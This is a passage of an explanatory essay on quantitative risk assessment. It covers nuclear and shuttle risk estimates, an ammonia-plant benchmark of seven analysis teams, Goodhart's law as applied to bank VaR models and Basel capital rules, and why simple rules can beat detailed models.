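Operators have also improved their plants, so the early accidents may be a poor guide to present risk. The evidence that these improvements have reduced risk is mixed. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) used calculated core damage frequencies to show how reactors had become safer from one generation to the next, but those frequencies come from the method being tested. Rose and Sweeting looked for evidence of learning in the accident record and found little or none, depending on the database. With so few accidents, however, they could easily have missed a real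 improvement.

A third objection is that many calculations cover only failures inside the plant, while the record includes accidents from any cause. If so, Fukushima is not evidence against a model that left out tsunamis. That may excuse the modellers, but people living near a reactor want to know the risk from all causes. Lewis and colleagues were already unconvinced in 1978 by the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

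Even with these allowances, the record is hard to reconcile with the most optimistic estimates. If the worldwide rate had been one in 100,000, the chance of three or more accidents would have been only about 0.1%.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA's shuttles flew 135 times, and the crew died on two of those flights, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. After the first accident, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated it, asked people at NASA how likely such a loss was. He reported that working engineers estimated the odds at about 1 in 100 and management at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he remarked, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

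Feynman also gave a reason to believe the engineers. A range safety officer had reviewed the records of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket, since the total included early mistakes that engineers had since corrected. He thought special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100.

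If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. With a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been 39%. The flight record can therefore show that an estimate is very bad, but it is much less help in choosing between reasonable ones. An early PRA for the shuttle, which Apostolakis cites, gave a 90% range from 1 in 230 to 1 in 76. The chance of two or more losses would be 12% at the low end of that range and 53% at the high end.

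In 2011 NASA analysts reassessed the shuttle programme using their latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience. They put the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones, with most of the improvement coming from changes made after the two accidents. If they were right, even the engineers who told Feynman the risk was 1 in 100 had been far too optimistic. But *Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight, and at a risk of 1 in 10 there was only an 8% chance of completing the first 24 safely. Either NASA was lucky or the 2011 estimate for the early flights is somewhat too high.

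The managers' figure should not be blamed on PRA. Apostolakis doubts that the old studies behind such low figures received the kind of peer review that modern ones do.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Having several teams assess the same plant shows whether analysts agree, without waiting for an accident. If their answers differ a thousandfold, most of them must be wrong. A European project called ASSURANCE made such a comparison between 1998 and 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from six countries analysed an ammonia store that supplied a fertiliser factory. The store had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes and ten smaller pressurised tanks, and received ammonia by ship, truck and pipeline. All the teams got the same documents, could join one site visit and could question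 the staff.

Each team listed the hazards and analysed them by its own methods, along with 11 accidents that every team had to include. Six of the teams calculated probabilities. The seventh only counted how many independent things had to go wrong before each accident could happen. When the first results differed widely, the organisers fixed some assumptions, such as the length of pipe and the number of deliveries a year, and the teams recalculated their frequencies.

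| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, first round | The same, with common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture or disconnection of the ship's unloading arm | 1,400 | 600 |
| Rupture or disconnection of the truck's unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

The disagreement about the pipe was mostly a misunderstanding. One team analysed 10 metres of it and others up to 900, and the teams disagreed on whether it carried ammonia all year or for only a few hours. Lauridsen and colleagues accept that such differences came partly from the exercise itself, because the teams had limited contact with the plant's staff and the accident descriptions were ambiguous.

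For the truck's unloading arm, one team's estimate was an outlier, and the other teams' figures were within a factor of 40 of one another. That team had divided the accident into four possible causes: the arm could break, the truck could move, a flange could be defective, or someone could make a bad connection. Failure data existed only for the first, so the team guessed how likely the other three were, and its guesses were so high that they determined the result. The outlier may not have been the worst analysis, because trucks do sometimes drive off with the hose still attached. For the truck's tank, the spread grew in the second round because one team raised its estimate about 600-fold.

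The teams also disagreed about the consequences. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one team assumed that only 40% of the roof would fail. Estimates of how much ammonia would evaporate if a ship's tank spilled it on the water ranged from 8% to 60%. Estimates of how far the gas would spread in unfavourable weather while still concentrated enough to kill about 1% of the people exposed ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

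A town planner would have had trouble using such results. Some countries restrict building where a resident's yearly risk of death from a plant is above a set limit. For a limit of one in 100,000, one team estimated the average radius of that zone at 125 metres and another at 1,310 metres. The estimates were closer for a limit of one in a million, ranging from 820 to 1,676 metres.

Lauridsen and colleagues also mention an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which the teams' estimates differed by much more than each team's own error range. Lewis had found the same overconfidence among the analysts in the reactor study.

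### Rae's three claims

In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) searched for evidence on whether quantitative risk assessment works. They found "insufficient evidence" that it is fit for purpose in general, and noted the same shortage for financial risk models. They tested three claims that users of quantitative risk assessment make, openly or by implication.

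Rae and colleagues reject the strongest claim for risk assessment, that its final number is accurate enough to base decisions on. A method can't be accurate if competent people who apply it to the same plant get very different answers, and in benchmark exercises like ASSURANCE the answers differed by up to a factor of a million. A decision needs more accuracy when the estimate is closer to the limit. In one NRC study, the estimated risk of early deaths at two reactors was a tenth of the target, so an error of more than a factor of ten could have hidden a failure to meet it. If the estimate had been a millionth of the target, a very rough calculation would have been enough.

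A weaker claim is that putting numbers on risks improves safety more than similar work without numbers. Rae and colleagues found this plausible but untested. The weakest claim is that putting numbers on risks does some good. They accept this but consider it a poor defence of such an expensive method. They don't recommend giving it up. They believe a good assessment probably helps people design safer systems, and that many of the same flaws affect assessments without numbers.

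The difficulty is telling a good assessment from a bad one, so they compiled a catalogue of flaws and sorted them by how much damage they do. An assessment must be free of the flaws at one level before it can move up to the next:

- At the first level, nobody could repeat the work, because the analysts haven't stated their sources, their methods or the boundary of the system.
- At the second, mistakes swamp the result. The analysts may have ignored human error or natural disasters, used different assumptions in different chapters, or produced a figure that suspiciously matches the regulator's target.
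- At the third, the picture is roughly right but distorted, for example because the analysts treated linked failures as independent or questioned their experts carelessly.
- At the fourth, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from gaps in the data and the science.

A reviewer can use the list to reject a bad assessment, but an assessment that passes may still give the wrong number. Rae and colleagues describe the ranking as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

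### Three million years without an accident

Why has nobody simply checked the numbers against experience? Suppose a company claims that its plant has at most a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident each year. If the true yearly rate is λ, the chance of running for T years without an accident is:

P(no accident) = e^(−λT)

To support the claim with 95% confidence, the plant must run for so long that a rate above one in a million would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no accidents. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives:

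T = ln(20) / 0.000001 ≈ 3,000,000 years

Pooling experience from many plants helps, but not enough. The 449 reactors operating worldwide at the end of 2021 would together need about 6,700 years without an accident, with no changes to their design. Even if there had never been a reactor accident anywhere, 19,000 reactor-years of operation would support only a claim of about one in 6,300 per reactor-year. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues counted some 300 reactor-years for the largest commercial reactors, which could support only a claim of one in 100. One of the seven reviewers, Frank von Hippel, doubted that analysts could ever use PRA to show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

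A single plant's safety record is almost no evidence of whether its risk estimate was accurate. A plant with a one-in-a-million chance of an accident each year has a 99.996% chance of running for 40 years without one. A plant that is a thousand times more dangerous still has a 96% chance, so the owners of both will probably conclude that their risk estimates were right.

Engineers can check the parts of a model more easily than the whole. Pumps and valves fail often enough for the NRC to update its figures from experience. In *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, Pasman and Rogers call experimental validation of rare disasters "virtually impossible", but describe how analysts can learn from near misses. Analysts collect records of leaks, alarms and emergency shutdowns from a whole industry over 20 or 30 years, and use them to estimate how often each safeguard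 fails. The estimate for the disaster is then based on more than a few accidents. It still depends on the event tree that connects a small leak to an explosion, and the records don't cover accident sequences that have never started.

### Ranking hazards and finding weak points

Analysts who disagree about a number may still agree on what to worry about first. In the first round of ASSURANCE, all six teams that used probabilities ranked the catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely accident. After the recalculation, only four of them did, but all six ranked failure of the ship's unloading arm as the most likely, although their estimates ran from about once in 77,000 years to once in 125. The team that had only counted safeguards put the truck's tank among its most likely accidents because it ignored how strong each safeguard was. The teams' agreement doesn't prove their rankings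 right, since they shared much of their training and some of their data. Risk also depends on an accident's consequences, and the teams' disagreements about the gas cloud could change which accident matters most.

The better evidence comes from faults that engineers found and then fixed. Rasmussen's team found that a problem with check valves, which should let water through in only one direction, contributed most to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor. The reactors' owners had dealt with it by the time Lewis's group reported. The team also found a path that traditional safety reviews had missed, by which radioactive material could bypass the containment building. While the chemical weapons incinerator in Tooele, Utah, was being built, analysts found that vapour from the weapons could build up and ignite in an airlock that fed a furnace, and that this dominated the risk to workers.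 The builders added a vent, and the operators limited how long anything could stay in the airlock.

A team can discover a bad valve or an unventilated airlock without estimating the total risk correctly. Lewis and colleagues therefore recommended using event trees and fault trees to set priorities for research and inspection, even where the data were too poor for a reliable total. Rae and colleagues suggest that several assessments of one plant could all be useful even if their totals differed wildly, since each team might notice something the others missed. They could not find a controlled comparison showing that engineers discover more with the calculations than the same engineers would without them for the same money.

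## Why does a risk measure fail once people are judged by it?

The seven teams that disagreed about the ammonia store had nothing to gain from a low estimate, but a bank does if its own risk model determines how much shareholders' money it must hold against losses. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He has since called this a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*.

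Governments were then starting to fight inflation by limiting the growth of the money supply. Suppose prices have usually risen a year or two after bank deposits grew quickly. If a central bank caps the growth of deposits, banks have a reason to offer accounts the cap doesn't cover, and customers have a reason to use them. Deposits stay under the cap while spending rises as before. The original pattern may have been real, as Steele (1999) points out in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, but it could have depended on the institutions that existed when economists collected the data.

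### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's remark doesn't explain why the regularity collapses. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. Each involves a *proxy*, something measurable used in place of the thing one cares about. For example, a patient's medical costs might be used to measure how ill she is.

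*Regressional* Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. Suppose an investor scores assets for safety, and each score M is the asset's true safety G plus some random noise:

M = G + noise

An asset with a very high score is probably safe, but it has probably also been lucky with the noise. If G and the noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, and scores are measured from the average, then:

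average true safety of assets with score M = M × σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here σ₁² is the variance of true safety and σ₂² is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, the fraction is one half. An asset that looks safer than the mean by two standard deviations of true safety is then, on average, only one standard deviation safer. The investor is disappointed even though nobody has cheated and the scores are right on average across all assets, because she bought the assets with the highest scores.

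Manheim and Garrabrant say that every inexact measure is subject to this effect. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the effect the easiest of the four to correct, because Bayes' theorem gives the size of the correction. An investor who knows how noisy her scores are can halve them all. She would still buy the same assets, since halving doesn't change their ranking, but she would set aside more money in case they fail.

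The correction depends on the noise following a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the effect is very weak in that case but can become strong when very large errors are more common. A higher score may then indicate a worse asset among the top scorers. Suppose 10,000 loans are scored with the same noise as before, but a clerk accidentally adds ten standard deviations to the scores of ten loans picked at random. Those ten will almost certainly rank highest. On average they are no safer than any other loan, while the ten ranked just below them are over two standard deviations safer than average.

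In *extremal* Goodhart, people who select for an extreme score end up in conditions where the usual relationship between the score and their goal no longer holds. Someone looking for safe investments might pick those whose prices have moved least over the past year. This works fairly well among ordinary shares, but the steadiest prices of all include currencies that a central bank is holding nearly fixed. The Swiss franc barely moved against the euro in the months before January 2015, when Switzerland's central bank stopped holding it down and it rose by roughly 20% in a day. The investor could not have learned of this risk from data on ordinary shares.

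*Causal* Goodhart happens when a regulator's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Suppose plants with few overdue repairs have fewer accidents, mainly because good managers keep up with repairs and run the rest of the plant well too. A regulator notices this and sends contractors to clear the backlog at every plant. Some of the repairs may prevent accidents, but management has not improved, and the backlog no longer shows which plants are well managed. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this can happen even when the regulator understood the original relationship correctly.

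*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone whose aims differ from those of the person who set the measure. In the usual example, which may be untrue, British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. A plant manager whose bonus depends on having few reported leaks can fix the leaks or discourage people from reporting them, and the second may well be cheaper.

### The crashes of 1987 and 1998

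Finance has the best-documented cases of risk measures that failed in use, and most of them involve *value-at-risk* (VaR). VaR estimates the loss that a portfolio will not exceed, with a stated probability, over a stated period. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three times a year.

*The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2001) proposes a corollary to Goodhart's law: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." It argues that a forecast of financial risk, unlike a weather forecast, changes what it predicts, because people buy and sell in response. This hardly matters in calm times, when some people are selling while others buy. But in a crisis they all want to sell at once, and a model estimated from calm years gives little guidance.

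His main example is the Russian crisis of 1998. By the middle of that year, most financial institutions were using similar models, estimated from several years of quiet markets, and many had similar limits on their VaR. Then the volatility of some assets, a measure of how widely their prices swing, went from 16 to 40. VaR rises roughly in proportion to volatility, so the VaR of an unchanged position would have risen to two and a half times its earlier level. A bank that held only such assets and was already at its limit would have had to sell 60% of them to get back under it. With many institutions selling at once, prices fell further and buyers became scarcer, so limits that would have protected a single bank made the crisis worse.

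Something similar had happened in the stock market crash of 1987. Many investors were using *portfolio insurance*, a strategy of trading futures contracts to limit losses if shares fell. It worked as long as enough people took the other side of the trades. When everyone who used it tried to make the same trades on the same day, the futures markets stopped working properly.

Daníelsson acknowledges that regulation played no direct role in 1987, so a shared model can do this kind of damage without a regulator. He also grants that most banks would sensibly reduce their holdings when risk jumps, whatever the rules require. He reasonably argues that regulators have to prove that their rules don't make crises worse. But his claim that the rules did so in 1998 is also hard to prove, because nobody can rerun that year without the VaR limits to see how much they added to the crisis.

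He had firmer evidence that the models were inaccurate. Using at least 15 years of daily prices for shares, bonds, currencies and commodities, he had several standard models forecast the next day's VaR throughout the 1990s, about 2,500 times for each asset. For each model and asset, he divided the number of breaches (days on which the loss exceeded the forecast) by the expected number. A good model has a ratio close to 1. For the most common type, the *normal variance-covariance model*, which assumes that returns follow a bell curve, the ratio ranged from 0.37 to 2.18, or about nine breaches for one asset and 55 for another when 25 were expected. Every model overestimated the risk of bonds and underestimated that of Microsoft shares.

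Daníelsson considered a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 acceptable. This is a strict standard, since chance alone would put a perfect model outside that range about 27% of the time, if breaches are independent. But chance can't plausibly explain 55 breaches when a model implies 25. He also made the test easy by using single assets, so the models didn't have to account for how assets move together. In a study he cites, the correlation between American and German shares was 8.6% in months when both markets rose and 52% when both fell. So a bank can't rely on one market to offset losses in the other when it most needs to.

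These ratios measure how well the models forecast. They don't test Goodhart's law, because Daníelsson ran the models himself and gained nothing from a low number. He thought a skilled risk manager could build a much better model for a particular purpose, but a bank reporting its total risk to a regulator was more likely to use a standard one.

### A loss outside the 99%

A bank can also take on a risk that its VaR leaves out. Suppose it receives $1 million for a contract that requires it to pay $100 million if some rare event happens within the year. The probability of the event is 0.8%, so the bank keeps the $1 million in 99.2% of cases and its 99% VaR shows no loss.

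*Expected shortfall* is the average result in the worst cases, here the worst 1%. In four-fifths of those cases the bank loses $99 million, which is the payment minus the premium, and in the remaining fifth it still gains $1 million:

0.8 × (−99) + 0.2 × 1 = −79

The average result is therefore a loss of $79 million. A trader who sells one such contract a year has a 92% chance of going ten years without a loss and collecting ten bonuses.

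If the bank sells ten of these contracts on ten unrelated events, the chance of at least one payment rises to nearly 8%, and the bank's 99% VaR is $90 million. If it sells all ten on the same event, it has a 0.8% chance of losing $990 million, but its VaR still shows no loss. A bank trying to keep its VaR low would put everything on one event, which is the opposite of what a regulator would want. Daníelsson gives a similar example with 100 bonds, in which spreading the money across all of them produces a higher VaR than putting it into one.

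He also describes how a bank can reduce a VaR it considers too high. It buys and sells options so that the loss at the 1% point shrinks, in exchange for a lower average profit and larger losses beyond that point. The trades are legal, and they let the bank report less risk even though it has taken on more.

### How banks came to calculate their own requirements

Bank *capital* is the money that shareholders have put in or left in the business, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders do. Shareholders usually want less of it than regulators do, because the same profit spread over less capital gives a higher return. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for capital.

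The Basel Committee's first accord, in 1988, used a few broad categories of risk. A bank had to hold capital worth 8% of its *risk-weighted assets*, and nearly every loan to a company had a weight of 100%. A loan of $1 million therefore required $80,000 of capital, whether the borrower was a solid manufacturer or close to bankruptcy. This gave banks a reason to prefer riskier borrowers, who paid more interest but didn't increase the capital the bank had to hold. Banks had learned to work around the categories, which were a proxy for risk.

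Making the requirement follow the actual risk was a sensible response, and the banks knew their own risks best. In 1996 the Committee let them use VaR from their own models for losses on trading. A bank calculated its VaR for a ten-day period and multiplied the result by at least three. Most banks got the ten-day figure by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten. For a bank with a one-day VaR of $1 million, this gives:

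1 × √10 × 3 ≈ $9.5 million

The square-root rule assumes that daily returns are independent, are equally volatile and follow a bell curve. Daníelsson wrote that all three assumptions are false, and that a ten-day figure of $1.5 million or $6 million would be as plausible as the usual $3.2 million. With the multiplier, the requirement could be anywhere from $4.5 million to $18 million. Risk managers told him they knew about the problem and used the rule because regulators demanded a ten-day number.

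The next accord, Basel II, extended the approach to ordinary lending. With its supervisor's approval, a bank could estimate each borrower's probability of default and enter it into a formula for the risk weight. The table shows the result for three different estimates on a $1 million loan to a company, assuming the bank would lose 45% of the money in a default and the loan has two and a half years to run.

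| Bank's estimate of the yearly chance of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 70% | $55,700 |
| 1.0% | 92% | $73,900 |
| 1.5% | 106% | $84,500 |

Lowering a borrower's estimated probability of default from 1.5% to 0.5% cuts the bank's capital requirement for the loan by about a third. Nobody could tell which estimate was right from whether that one borrower later defaulted.

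### German banks and their borrowers

Across many thousands of loans, however, researchers can compare the estimates with the defaults. When Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, banks could use their own models or keep a more traditional approach, and those that chose models switched in stages. Some loans were therefore under the new rules while others in the same economy were still under the old ones. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this staggered start and the German central bank's records of individual loans to compare the two groups.

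Actual default rates exceeded the banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, a large error by the standards of the table above. Loans that banks had made under the model-based approach also had higher default rates and losses than the others, but significantly lower risk weights. In this comparison, banks needed less capital for the riskier loans, although the approach was supposed to require more.

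The low estimates alone don't prove manipulation. Banks were heading into a financial crisis in 2007, and an honest model built on earlier, better years would also have predicted too few defaults. But a general downturn doesn't easily explain why the loans under the new approach did worse than other loans at the time. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, according to an earlier draft of *The limits of model-based regulation*. They would have had little reason to do so if they believed the borrowers were safer.

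In the published version of the paper, which adds a comparison between banks, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) found that banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain from it. We would expect this pattern from adversarial Goodhart but not from plain forecasting error. Since banks chose their own approach, the two groups of loans may also have differed in other ways, and the study covers one country in an unusual period. Still, its comparison group makes it much better evidence for Goodhart's law in risk regulation than the stories about 1987 and 1998.

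Behn and colleagues reported in a working paper for the European Central Bank that the reform also lowered large banks' capital requirements, and that these banks expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had not adopted the models. A small bank could lose business simply because a competitor could afford to build a model.

### Better measures

Defenders of model-based rules can accept most of this and answer that VaR was a poor choice of measure. Expected shortfall puts the $100 million contract at a loss of $79 million, so the bank can no longer hide the loss beyond the 1% point. It also never penalises a bank for spreading its risks. Daníelsson agreed that the measure would prevent the options trick. The Basel Committee has since adopted expected shortfall in its rules for trading risk, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB).

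Expected shortfall stops the bank from exploiting the 1% cut-off, but the bank can still choose an optimistic estimate of the rare event's probability. If it claims 0.1% instead of 0.8%, expected shortfall drops from $79 million to $9 million. Ten years without a payment would do little to show which estimate is right, for the same reason that a single plant's safety record can't confirm its risk estimate.

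Regulators check VaR models by *back-testing*, which means counting the days on which losses exceeded the forecast. Under the 1996 rules, a bank with more than four breaches in 250 trading days faced a higher multiplier. If breaches are independent, a bank with an accurate model still has an 11% chance of being penalised, and a bank whose losses exceed the forecast twice as often as they should has a 44% chance of avoiding the penalty. Testing for longer makes both errors rarer, but a bad model can then do more harm before regulators detect it. Back-testing also covers only fairly common losses. A bank that sold the $100 million contract would usually pass, because the contract causes no loss in most years. Expected shortfall is harder to back-test than VaR, as Daníelsson noted, because it needs much more data on the largest losses.

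Regulators can also limit how much a bank gains from a low estimate. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an *output floor*. A bank may use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets can't go below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give. Suppose the standard formulas give $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion. The bank must then use $72.5 billion, so at 8% its capital requirement is $5.8 billion instead of $4.8 billion, and an even lower estimate from its models wouldn't reduce it.

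The floor works without anyone having to prove that the bank's estimates are wrong, but it leaves some room for gaming. A bank whose models give $90 billion could still cut its requirement by $1.4 billion by lowering that figure to the floor. A bank already at the floor has its requirement set by the standard formulas, so it again has a reason to choose the riskiest borrowers within each standard category.

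### The floor at the end of 2026

The European Union has applied most of the new Basel rules since January 2025. It is raising its output floor in steps, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030, with temporary relief for some kinds of lending until the end of 2032. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) reports that the full floor would raise banks' risk charges by 8% on average by 2033. The increase may never reach that level. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) compares several options for changing the floor and finds that making the temporary relief permanent would cut requirements the most.

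The EU has also postponed its version of the FRTB by two years. In June 2026 the European Commission adopted temporary changes, including a multiplier to offset capital increases for banks that would otherwise lose out (The Brussels Times, *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*). The changes were to apply for three years from January 2027 unless the European Parliament or the Council objected. The Commission was still preparing permanent reforms in December, according to Wilkes's *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (2026).

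Britain's version, Basel 3.1, is due to start on 1 January 2027, with the floor reaching 72.5% in 2030. Mok (2026), in *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes*, reports that Barclays faces an increase in its risk-weighted assets while Lloyds expects to benefit.

American regulators have chosen to rely much less on banks' own models. Their March 2026 proposal would replace the two parallel calculations that large banks now make with a single one based mostly on standard formulas, as Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* explains. A floor on model results would then serve little purpose, and the proposal leaves it out. According to Wilkes (2026) in *Europe’s next chore*, this has put European regulators in a difficult position, since a floor that applies only in Europe could put its banks at a disadvantage. The American rules were not yet final in early December. Michelle Bowman,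 the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress then that she expected to complete them soon, as the Turkish magazine Capital reported in *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*.

Giving up the models doesn't necessarily mean stricter rules. The American proposal would reduce large banks' capital by about 4.8%, whereas a 2023 plan would have raised it by 20% (Schroeder, 2026, *Pourquoi les banques de Wall Street souhaitent que les démocrates soutiennent leur plan d'allègement des exigences de fonds propres*). Michael Barr, who led the 2023 plan, voted against the new one because he thought it would increase the risk to the financial system. How much capital banks should hold is a separate decision from how to measure their risk, and lobbying can change either decision.

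Daníelsson concluded in 2001 that crude capital ratios might be the only workable rule until risk models improved. The leverage ratio, the crudest one in use, does not weight assets by risk.

### Where the pressure is weak

Goodhart wrote that regularities "tend" to collapse, and many don't. A maintenance crew that logs pump failures to decide which spare parts to buy has no reason to leave any out. The log becomes less reliable if the manager's bonus depends on it. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the importance of these effects depends on how much effort goes into optimising the proxy. In Germany, banks with less to gain from underreporting risk did it less. A test of an AI model is also more informative while nobody is training models to pass it.

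Although Daníelsson criticized risk models, he wrote that they had been enormously useful inside banks for pricing contracts and managing risk. A trader who misprices an option loses money, so she wants the model to be accurate. But if the bank uses the same model to set her trading limits, it gives her a reason to look for trades whose risk the model underestimates, just as a bank has when a regulator judges it by a model.

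Removing the incentive to cheat doesn't help with the other mechanisms. The investor who picked the quietest prices had every reason to want an accurate measure of risk, and she still ended up with the Swiss franc. Honest banks would also have had to sell in 1998 if they all had the same limit. Daníelsson thought that no single technique could cause such a crisis if every institution had its own trading strategy. If a regulator makes all banks use one formula, their results are easier to compare and harder to manipulate, but the banks also have more reason to hold the same assets and sell them at the same time.

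## When does a simple rule do better than a detailed model?

A bank's *leverage ratio* is its capital divided by its total assets. A bank with $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets has a ratio of 4%, whether it holds government bonds or loans to struggling companies. The ratio leaves out nearly everything the bank knows about its risks, but among the world's largest banks it predicted failure in the crisis of 2007 to 2009 better than the usual ratio, which weights assets by risk.

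### Bias and variance

Someone who fits a model to a sample of past cases would have got a somewhat different model from another sample. The expected squared error of its predictions has three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

*Bias* is the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction over many samples. *Variance* is how much its predictions change from one sample to the next, and *noise* is the error that no method can remove. A detailed model can follow the truth closely, so it tends to have little bias. But it has to estimate many quantities, and chance variation in the sample affects each estimate.

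Suppose a simple rule requires one estimate from n past cases, a detailed model requires nine, and each estimate adds 10/n to the variance. The rule has a bias of 2 because it omits something that matters, while the model has no bias. Leaving aside the noise, which is the same for both, the rule's mean squared error is 4 + 10/n and the model's is 90/n.

| Number of past cases | Error of the simple rule | Error of the detailed model |
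|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 4.25 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.9 |

The simple rule does better than the model when there are fewer than 20 cases, and worse when there are more. If the rule's bias were 1 instead of 2, it would stay ahead until there were 80 cases. Only cases that are still relevant count. If the market changed completely 15 years ago, an analyst with a century of yearly records has only 15 useful cases, so she would do better with the simple rule.

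Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, use London's daily temperatures in 2000 to compare simple and flexible models. They describe fitting curves of increasing flexibility to 30 noisy observations and using each to predict the whole year. A cubic curve, which had the same form as the true one, predicted best. More flexible curves could pass closer to the 30 points but predicted the year less well. A quadratic curve was too simple but still predicted better than a tenth-degree curve.

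### Gigerenzer and the heart patients

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, one of Aikman's co-authors, argues that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to an environment, an idea he calls *ecological rationality*. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had used heuristics to explain why people depart from the standards of rational choice. Gigerenzer and his co-authors accept that when the probabilities are known, ignoring information can save effort but can't improve accuracy. When the probabilities are unknown, ignoring information can also make predictions more accurate.

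They connect this with Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, but the argument doesn't depend on that distinction. In the example of the rule and the model, the probabilities are well defined, and the forecaster has too few cases to estimate them.

Gigerenzer's best-known tool is the *fast-and-frugal tree*, a short list of yes-or-no questions in which every question can end the matter. Lee Green and David Mehr published one in 1997 for doctors deciding whether a patient with a suspected heart attack should go to intensive care:

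1. Does the electrocardiogram show an elevated ST segment (a particular stretch of the heartbeat's trace)? If so, treat the patient as high risk and stop.
2. If not, is chest pain the main symptom? If it isn't, treat the patient as low risk and stop.
3. If it is, does the patient have any other symptom from a short list? If so, the risk is high, and otherwise it is low.

A patient with a normal ST segment whose main complaint is dizziness goes to an ordinary ward after two questions. The usual statistical alternative, *logistic regression*, gives every symptom a weight, adds the weights and converts the total into a probability, so several mild signs can outweigh one serious one. In the tree, no later finding can outweigh an elevated ST segment. The tree should therefore work well where one sign is much more informative than the others, and badly where many weak signs matter about equally.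 According to Aikman and colleagues, the tree can sort patients more accurately than logistic regression.

### Fourteen ways to divide a portfolio

An even simpler rule for investors, *1/N*, is to put the same amount of money into each of N assets. It requires no estimates. Harry Markowitz's method, published in 1952, finds the best balance between expected return and volatility, but for 25 assets it requires estimates of 25 expected returns, 25 volatilities and 300 correlations.

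DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal division (1/N) with 14 optimising models on seven sets of returns. They tested each on months not used for estimation and measured the return per unit of risk, the riskless return an investor would consider equally good, and the amount of trading. None of the 14 models, including several Bayesian ones designed to allow for estimation error, was consistently better than equal division.

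An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), has an extreme example of what goes wrong. Two assets both have a true expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their correlation ρ is 0.99. The investor should put half her money in each, but she estimates the first asset's return at 9%. When the volatilities are equal, Markowitz's method gives the first asset this share of her money:

(μ₁ − ρμ₂) / [(1 − ρ)(μ₁ + μ₂)] = (0.09 − 0.0792) / (0.01 × 0.17) ≈ 6.35

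Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the estimated returns. She puts 635% of her money into the first asset and pays for it by selling short (selling borrowed shares) an amount of the second worth 535% of her money. She expects to earn about 14% a year. Her true expected return is still 8%, but her volatility has risen from 20% to 26%. If she couldn't sell short, she would put everything into the first asset and lose almost nothing from her mistake.

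Such restrictions also helped in the real data. The optimising model with the best return per unit of risk allowed no short selling and did not use expected returns. Even so, it was not statistically significantly better than 1/N on any of the seven datasets.

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that Markowitz's basic method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. That is 250 and 500 years, whereas investors usually use five or ten years of data. The estimates come from a formula with values chosen to resemble the American stock market, and the method would need less data if the best portfolio were much better than the equal one. Gelmini (2024) repeated the study and found that changing the length of the record or the holding period was not enough to beat equal division consistently.

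Critics answer that the models did badly because of poor inputs. The trade magazine Benefits Canada objects that equal division ignores essential investment knowledge, and cites the 2010 article *In Defense of Optimization: The Fallacy of 1/N*. Instead of taking her expected returns from the last ten years, an investor can assume that similar assets will earn similar returns, and she can see that 635% is absurd. Yuan and Zhou, in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, also looked for ways to beat the rule, because they considered the need for so much data a serious problem for investment theory.

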